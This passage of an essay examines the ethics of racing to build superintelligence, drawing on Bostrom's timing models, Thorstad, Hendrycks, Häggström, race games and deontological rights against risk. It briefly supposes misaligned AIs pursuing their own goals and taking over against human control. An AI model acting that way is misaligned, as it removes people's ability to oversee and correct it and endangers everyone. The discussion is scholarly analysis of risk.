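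In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it leads to paradox. This seems reasonable when the chance is one in 10^100, but it doesn't justify a developer in ignoring a risk of several per cent. Many experts put the risk from fast AI progress at least that high, and a leading developer might change the risk by a percentage point. The worry about fanaticism applies much more to a donor who hopes to change the risk by one in a billion.

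### Cluelessness

Even someone who accepts maximising expected value has to know which acts do so. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), illustrates how hard this is with the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. The stop delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay can change which child they have, and everything that child and its descendants do then follows from the stop.

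These effects don't fade, because each generation's choices change who is born in the next. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so the total of ten thousand effects would usually be about a hundred times the size of one.

Greaves thinks the old woman's case is still manageable. We have no more reason to expect that helping her leads to a tyrant's birth than that walking past does, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons of different kinds on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Greaves considers complex cluelessness a pressing problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *The Cluelessness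 Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the two kinds fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Slowing AI down looks like a complex case. A pause gives safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful country catch up, or let chips accumulate, making later progress more sudden. There is no reason to expect these effects to balance exactly.

That weakens the fifth premise, but the case for racing also depends on that premise. A developer that races to make the world safer has to predict that it will win, keep its lead and then use that lead to improve safety. Some smaller choices are much clearer than whether to pause. For example, it is hard to see how skipping a test for dangerous behaviour before a release would make humanity safer.

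### Risk aversion and a miserable future

Expected value theory also allows no extra caution about bad outcomes. Most people think it is reasonable to choose a guaranteed 30 units of something good over a coin toss between 100 and nothing, even though the toss has an expected value of 50. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens if people apply the same caution to humanity's future.

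In Pettigrew's model, humanity might survive for a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time. Their lives could be extraordinarily happy, or they could be as bad as the happy ones are good, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved nearly everyone. Pettigrew gives the happy future a chance of one in 100,000, the miserable one a chance of one in ten million, and extinction within a century a chance of one in a hundred. Most of the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. In expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is therefore worth about a billion years of very happy life, while saving a hundred young children is worth about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

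A risk-averse rule changes the weights. One simple version squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The weight of the happy future falls to one in ten billion, while the weight of the miserable one roughly doubles, to two in ten million, so the miserable future counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one. Since preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, under this rule it is worse than doing nothing, and hastening a painless extinction is better.

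Many people would treat this as proof that the theory is flawed. Pettigrew doesn't say whether they should. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that there is little reason to be so averse to risk, and that making the future less dangerous might be better than preventing it. Pettigrew also suggests that moral choices should reflect the risk attitudes of the people they affect. But today's choices help determine who will exist and what attitudes they will have. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that no known principle can combine people's attitudes when the population varies.

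Risk aversion does not support racing, because a superintelligence controlled by a dictator is one way to reach the miserable future. It does mean a cautious developer should care about who would control the AI as well as whether it might kill everyone. Risk aversion also does not solve the problem of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the best-known theory that treats risk aversion separately from the value of outcomes is still reckless unless that value has an upper limit.

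### If the danger never ends

Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, goes after the fourth premise in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts the others for the sake of argument and asks what follows if every century is as dangerous as this one. Let each century that humanity survives have value *v*, and let the risk of extinction in each century be *r*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is

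*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

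*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more to remove, but humanity can also expect to survive for less time afterwards. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only *v*, the value of one century.

If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v*, or five years of human life at its present value, instead of the more than ten million years in Bostrom's comparison.

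Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. If it doesn't grow, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*. People who think the risk is very high therefore have trouble showing that reducing it has astronomical value, unless they expect the risk to fall.

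Many of them do expect that. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", and that the risk will drop to a low level if people survive it. If the danger lasts for *N* centuries and the future after it has value *V*, Thorstad shows that the gain becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)*V*

The second part can be very large, because surviving now gives humanity a chance of reaching the safe period. The table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

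| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The period of danger has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by that much. Before he made his case for racing, Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the main source of danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a superintelligence that could take over Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

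Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most for a developer, that AI itself could end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from pandemics, wars and other AI systems. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that much of the danger from superintelligence comes from the transition to it and may not persist, and that assuming a constant risk would be overconfident. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the danger ends after this century and the risk then falls to 0.1%. The expected gain from a 10% cut is still about 2.1*v*, twenty-one times what it would be under constant risk.

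The arithmetic in this reply is convincing, but nobody knows whether 10% is reasonable. Developers would presumably keep replacing one superintelligence with another, and each replacement could go wrong. Even if Thorstad is right, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth ten years of life for the whole of humanity. That easily outweighs releasing a product a few months earlier, though it may not outweigh every other moral concern.

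### Whether AI minds could take humanity's place

The second premise is that good lives count equally, and it doesn't limit them to human lives. Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argued that this way of thinking could itself endanger humanity.

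Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems could be sentient, they might get far more happiness than humans from the same electricity. They would then resemble the "utility monster", an imaginary creature so good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians would have to give it everything. He notes that Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He thinks utilitarians who had to choose between them would almost certainly choose the AIs.

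Hendrycks also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% think AI will be fitter to survive. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has similarly said that "we should not resist succession", and Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Hendrycks treats such people separately from utilitarians because they value intelligence or evolutionary success more than wellbeing.

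Much of Hendrycks's evidence about utilitarians is weak. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates. The essay also lists friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leaders of effective altruism, which reveal little about what anyone would do. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries that they might accept a risk of it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians might see this as a terrible loss of future happiness and release AIs that could take over.

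Utilitarians have good reason to worry about the AI that companies are racing to build. As a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, which need not include anyone's wellbeing, even its own. Others add that AIs might not be capable of wellbeing, or might suffer. For a utilitarian, a universe full of machines that feel nothing would have no value, and one full of suffering machines would be worse than an empty one.

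Utilitarians can also apply Bostrom's arithmetic to the question of replacing humanity with AI. Spending a thousand years finding out whether AI minds can be happy would take a millionth of a billion-year future, while replacing humanity too soon could lose all of it. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible should therefore want people to stay in control for now and avoid irreversible steps. Doubt about utilitarianism itself is another reason to wait.

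The proposal to reserve 0.01% of resources for humans is less reassuring. If value is proportional to resources, a total utilitarian would give up the whole human share to make the AI future just over 0.01 percentage points more likely. The argument for waiting also fails if human control would be permanent. A utilitarian who was certain that AIs would be happier than humans and that the two could not share the universe would have to accept human extinction or reject total utilitarianism.

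Hendrycks takes this as a reason to reject impartiality and prefers Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those a person is more closely connected to. A commenter objects that he assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes one of its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another says the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. But rejecting total utilitarianism doesn't require weights like these. Parfit also thought extinction would be terrible because it would end art, science and philosophy, and someone who values these as human achievements can regret their end even if happy machines come afterwards.

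## Counting only people alive today

If billions of years of future lives count, a delay of a few years matters very little. A person-affecting view judges an outcome only by its effects on particular people, in this case those alive today. Delay matters much more on this view, because about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of living people counted. Under many of his assumptions, the best time is within a few years, even at a risk of catastrophe that most people would find shocking.

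### Surgery or Russian roulette

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI safety, call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone alive today will eventually die, most within a few decades.

Other critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays safe, but Bostrom points out that nobody is safe now, so he prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months. If the surgery succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

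In their slogan, Yudkowsky and Soares use "everyone dies" to mean that everyone dies at once and nobody comes afterwards, while Bostrom uses it to mean that people die one at a time, mostly in old age, and their children and grandchildren carry on. On a strictly person-affecting view, the difference matters only because people die sooner in the first case. Anyone who thinks it matters for other reasons will find Bostrom's slogan a poor answer to Yudkowsky and Soares.

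### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

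(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom warns that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. Developers can also launch later, when the risk may be lower.

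### How long to wait

Suppose people face a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, *p*, at a rate of *k* a year. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by *kp* per year of delay. Since a successful launch gives each person 1/*m*₁ years of life, that is worth *kp*/*m*₁ years, and people also live through the year of waiting. But each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and missing an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. The gain and the loss balance when

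*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

which gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to this level. The derivation comes from an appendix in which Bostrom writes expected life-years as a function of the launch date, finds where the slope is zero, and solves for the date. Solving for the risk instead gives the formula above.

With his figures, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and *k* is 0.1, a year's wait initially lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years of life expectancy. The 2.5% chance of dying during that year subtracts only 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. The gain and the loss become equal when the risk reaches 19%, after about 9.5 years. If *k* is 0.5, the risk has to fall to under 5%, but this takes only 4.8 years. If *k* is 0.01, safety research lowers the risk so slowly that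 waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 69%, so there is no reason to wait at all.

The assumption of a constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, just under 0.8% of eight billion, while Bostrom's *m*₀ is 2.5%. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the risk of dying comes towards the end of that time. If *m*₀ is 0.8% and *k* is 0.1, the best wait is 20 years instead of 9.5 for a starting risk of 50%, and 11 years instead of about three months for a starting risk of 20%. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right answers lie in between. The assumed life extension matters about as much. If a successful launch raises life expectancy only to 60, Bostrom's original death rate also gives waits of 20 and 11 years.

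### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling by 1% a year | Risk of 80%, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
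| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a launch comes centuries later, while the danger comes immediately. A better life after launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, it is worth waiting at any risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because once the benefit is large enough, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of living to enjoy it.

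Giving priority to the worse off usually favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people are more likely to die waiting and people with miserable lives have less to lose. The result reverses if living much beyond seventy adds little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, because the young then have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He rejects this view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

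### Hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an actual AGI to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Afterwards it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do even better to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

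It would be dangerous to follow only the first half of this advice and build AGI without pausing. In the same scenario, building AGI immediately without a pause leaves the risk at 20%. Five years of ordinary safety research lower it to 15.5%, and building AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years lowers it to about 10.5%.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delays the launch by about a year and a half. He notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to stop if a test fails.

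### What living people care about

People alive today care about more than how long and how well they and others live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, gives a good example in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. He expects almost any politician to call this a catastrophe, though it counts as no loss in Bostrom's model. He also compares Bostrom's approach to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others. That comparison is unfair, since the model gives eight billion people equal weight and, as another commenter points out, many committed altruists hold person-affecting views.

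Bostrom answers that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on current needs, and they leave debts to their successors. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but objects that they do care to some extent and the model gives this no weight.

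Giving even a little weight to future generations changes how long it is best to wait. One commenter reworked Bostrom's model on the assumption that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when only living people count, and they can expect 1,120 more years of life. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%.

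Bostrom says that grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but that young people might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two preferences roughly cancel out. This argument covers only children who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that he also cares about later generations, and that Bostrom omits this preference.

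Häggström thinks most people wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but some people clearly don't want to live for centuries or see society transformed. For someone who would gain nothing from a successful launch, the acceptable risk is zero. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objects that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replies that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

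Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim (developers should hurry) and retreating under criticism to a modest one (hurrying follows from a view Bostrom doesn't fully accept). Bostrom says the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics and is worth studying separately, as he studied the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also says the paper supports no particular policy. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the surgery analogy, which the paper's conclusion calls "appropriate" without adding that this depends on counting only people alive now.

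### Who lives longer, and how

Bostrom's averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose only one person in ten gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years and the rest stay at 40. The average rises to 176 years if the launch goes well, so launching raises the expected average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten face the danger and gain nothing. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited, the average would rise by about four hours.

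Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On the simplest model, then, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom gives two replies, both of which appeal to values that the model leaves out. He says that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes even when everybody had the same chance.

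The model also allows only two outcomes, death or a longer life. Several commenters fear a third, in which a few powerful people keep control of superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower.

Finally, people might live longer without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer to launch it. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He is also sceptical about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, because hardly anyone signs up for it. His critics are right that the main calculation should include the odds of a medical breakthrough, particularly since narrower AI systems might help produce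 one.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks a similar question about wealth. He considers a case in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often set *γ* at 2 or more. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times the average American's annual consumption.

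| *γ* | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption immediately | Growth of 10%, and life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk, because there is a limit to how much better consumption can make a life. Longer lives are different because, as Jones says, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change how long people can expect to live. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be willing to accept more risk than the rich, which fits Bostrom's claim about the worse off.

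In both models, therefore, nearly all of the case for accepting a large risk comes from the hope of much longer lives. Faster growth alone could justify a risk of a few per cent at most, on the usual assumptions about *γ*.

Jones's planner also counts people who aren't born yet. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but if it does, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. This compares taking the risk now with never having the technology, though. If people could get the same longevity a few decades later at much lower risk, future generations would gain far more from the delay. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extended the model to include pauses. An error in the code hid some of the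 results, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was sometimes best.

### When rivals choose the date

Bostrom and Jones both imagine a single planner. But Bostrom says that nobody controls the date, and that the best date in theory may not be achievable.

If rival developers cared only about the life expectancy of everyone alive, and agreed about the risks, they would all choose the same launch date and have no reason to race. But they could still race if each trusted its own system more than the other's. Suppose two developers each put the risk from their own system at 45% today and the risk from the other's at 50%, and safety research lowers each risk by about 10% of its current level each year. On Bostrom's figures, each developer expects a life expectancy of 770 years if it launches today, against 700 if its rival does. If it fears that the rival is about to launch, it will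 launch first, even though it believes that waiting about eight years would raise life expectancy to more than 900 years.

Private rewards add to the pressure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each improve their technology until they decide to stop for good. A better system earns its owner more and its rival less, and every advance of the leading system brings a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. A monopolist stops when the next advance would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Two competing firms take the technology at least that far and usually further. But if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

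Both firms may keep going until disaster is certain if the news travels slowly enough, or if each thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Even the monopolist stops too late by Bostrom's standard if it counts only its lost profits and ignores everyone else's deaths.

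Developers describe the problem similarly. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to reach.

Competition doesn't always make everyone hurry. In Tan's model, states deploy at an expected loss under some conditions, but both sides may prefer to wait and learn more when the prize is uncertain enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes pausing a self-interested state's best choice, with the threshold depending on how far ahead the state is. In some cases the two states face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause too. The benefits Bostrom has in mind could make restraint easier, because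 a cure for ageing would also help people in the losing country if the winner shared it.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. This needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He worries that wider pauses could come too early, push research into military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate. One commenter replies that most of these are ways for a pause to fail, and that an effective pause would also limit chips and algorithms.

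By Bostrom's account, the leader is only a few months ahead. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a three-month pause lowers it to 19.5%. If he is right about the burst of progress once AGI exists, the same pause lowers it to about 15%. The leader could wait longer only by giving up its lead or persuading its rivals to wait as well.

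## Rights, consent and the imposing of risk on others

Deontologists think it matters a great deal whether the people at risk agreed to it, which total lives and average life expectancy don't reflect. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver suggests jumping the gap to save five minutes. Almost any passenger would refuse to take a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

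Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release the model GPT-5, and lists three differences. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might kill eight billion people rather than just four. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman an even stronger obligation to hold back.

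The larger benefits surely count in Altman's favour, and the comparison would be fairer if the taxi were on its way to a hospital. But taxi passengers, unlike people exposed to risk from AI, chose to get in and can get out. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no such catastrophe followed. That doesn't settle whether the release was wrong, because a driver who clears the gap may still have wronged his passengers by taking the risk.

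### A right against risk

The deontological argument against racing has five premises:

1. Everyone has a right that other people not kill them.
2. Anyone with that right also has a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death, unless they consent or something else justifies it.
3. Developers who race to build superintelligence expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
4. Most people have not consented to this.
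5. The hoped-for benefits do not justify the risk without their consent.

It follows that developers wrong the people they endanger, even if no catastrophe happens.

Philosophers usually defend the second premise with a case of Russian roulette. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and B never finds out. Judith Thomson called this a "pure" risk, one that never turns into harm. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) lists signs that A has infringed a right of B's: no amount of fun for A could justify the act, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and a court could punish A for it.

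Philosophers disagree about what a person loses when someone else exposes them to a risk. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reports two opposed answers. Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry thinks that talk of risk only reflects our ignorance. If a toxin makes a quarter of workers ill, each worker either has the bodily traits that make it dangerous or doesn't, so the "25% risk" is not a further harm to any of them. But Perry agrees that imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people also have an interest in the safety of the things that matter most to them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) explains that John Oberdiek compares a risk to a death trap laid in someone's path, which takes away a safe option even if that person never steps on it.

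Developers might say that they, unlike A, don't intend to put anybody at risk. Thomson suggested that intention might explain what is wrong with roulette, and David McCarthy developed the idea. Smith gives a good counterexample, in which A's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays roulette on B. A only wants the toast and may even regret the risk, but what he does is hardly any better. Developers have a much better goal, so their critics have to show that it isn't good enough to justify the risk.

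### If every act carries some risk

Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could permissibly make toast or drive a car. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

One possible solution is to give people a right only against risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in 1974, doubted that a defender of rights could justify such a threshold. On the traditional view, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a theory with no minimum for harm has no principled way to set one for probability.

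Thresholds also give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose A has 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet, and A picks one at random and fires it at B. The chance of killing B is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but Smith thinks a bystander would still be permitted to stop A by force. Or suppose a man wants to dump a toxic chemical. He can put it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand risk of poisoning, or in a river, where a million people downstream would each face a one-in-a-million risk. Only dumping it in the pond exposes anyone to a risk above the threshold, but if the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of poisoning somebody.

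Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk is as high as the risk of the catastrophe itself. If AI researchers' estimates are even roughly right, that risk is far above the usual thresholds. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for a worrying risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% risk is a hundred times higher than one in 10,000. The difficulty of choosing a threshold is therefore no excuse for imposing the risk, unless a developer has good evidence that the researchers' estimates are too high by a factor of a hundred or more.

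Smith's own solution is to also measure risk by how much explanation the harm would need. If B dies when A plays Russian roulette, the death needs no special explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If B dies because A made toast, people will ask about the wiring, the gas supply and why A didn't put the fire out. Smith proposes that people have a right against actions that could harm them without anything abnormal happening, however improbable the harm. On this view, it matters a great deal how well developers understand what they build. A company's loss of control over a superintelligence would need a special explanation if several well-tested safeguards had all failed at once, but not if the company had no reliable way to control it in the first place.

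McCarthy sets no threshold and thinks that imposing any risk on someone infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can outweigh the infringement. Wanting toast would then be reason enough to put a neighbour at slight risk, which makes rights very easy to override. Others say that whoever infringes a right owes compensation. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) considers this as impractical as a threshold. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Developers could pay in advance, but if each person wanted $50,000 (an invented figure) to accept a 1% risk of death, the bill would be $400 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year.

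Hansson's answer is more promising. He thinks people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from the roads and obey the same rules. This explains why driving is acceptable and playing Russian roulette on someone isn't, even if the chance of death is very small.

Racing to build superintelligence doesn't fit well with the idea of a fair exchange of risks that benefits everyone exposed to them. A farmer in Malawi exposes OpenAI's staff to no comparable risk, so there is no exchange. A developer could reply that, on Bostrom's assumptions, the farmer's life expectancy would rise even if the risk of catastrophe were high. That might meet the requirement that the farmer benefit, provided the farmer actually got the medicine that superintelligence made possible, but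 the system would still have to be fair.

### Absolute prohibitions and the two skiers

Some deontologists hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, thought this about knowingly punishing an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why such views have trouble with probability. If the prohibition covers any chance that the accused is innocent, courts can never punish anybody. If it applies only when the accused is certainly innocent, it forbids almost nothing. If it starts at some probability in between, two punishments can each be permissible but forbidden together, because their combined risk passes the threshold.

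Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this last difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He is permitted to kill a murderer but never an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing, and so whether they are innocent. Suppose the prohibition applies when the chance of innocence is above 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems he may not shoot both.

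In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney replies that a deontologist should judge each choice separately, even if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. He admits that this has an odd result. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, he faces a single choice with a 15% risk and may not shoot, although he would be permitted to shoot both if he could aim at them one at a time.

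Judging choices separately also lets risks pile up. If someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others, it seems that she may do so a thousand times, with different people each time. By then she will almost certainly have killed an innocent person. One way to prevent this is to give everyone a lifetime budget of moral risk. Tarsney finds that implausible, because one person could then be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, merely for having used up more of her budget.

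A risk budget makes more sense for AI than in Tarsney's example. In his example, each action endangers different people, so nobody faces more than a 1% risk. Each new AI model endangers the same eight billion people, so the risk to each person accumulates.

### The Faust parameter
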